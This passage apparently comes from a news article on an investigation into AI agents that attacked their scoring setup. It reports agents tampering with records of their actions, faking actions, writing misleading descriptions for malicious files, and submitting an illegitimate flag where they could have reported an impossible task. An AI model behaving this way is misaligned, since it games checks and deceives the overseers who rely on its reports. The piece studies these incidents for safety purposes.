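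It is unclear how far we can trust what the agents wrote, because at least 20% of them showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts contain actions that agents successfully faked, all in small tests. Yet the investigators found no sign that agents altered their written reasoning to deceive the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wondered whether its reasoning was logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the apparent lack of deception in the reasoning may result from training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write there.

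If so, the reasoning is probably more candid than it would be if the agents expected someone to judge it, but it is still incomplete evidence. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks, but some gave malicious files misleading descriptions that people at Hugging Face might have read. We can't tell from the reasoning alone whether these agents meant to deceive those people or had learned that such descriptions work.

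Learning more would require changing what such agents believe and seeing what they do. For example, researchers could tell them that the scorer checks only the flag, or that nobody will penalise them for reporting an impossible task. If most then reported it, the attack would look like a response to a mistaken view of what OpenAI wanted. If they still submitted the illegitimate flag, they would seem to care about the score itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish how agents would behave in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.
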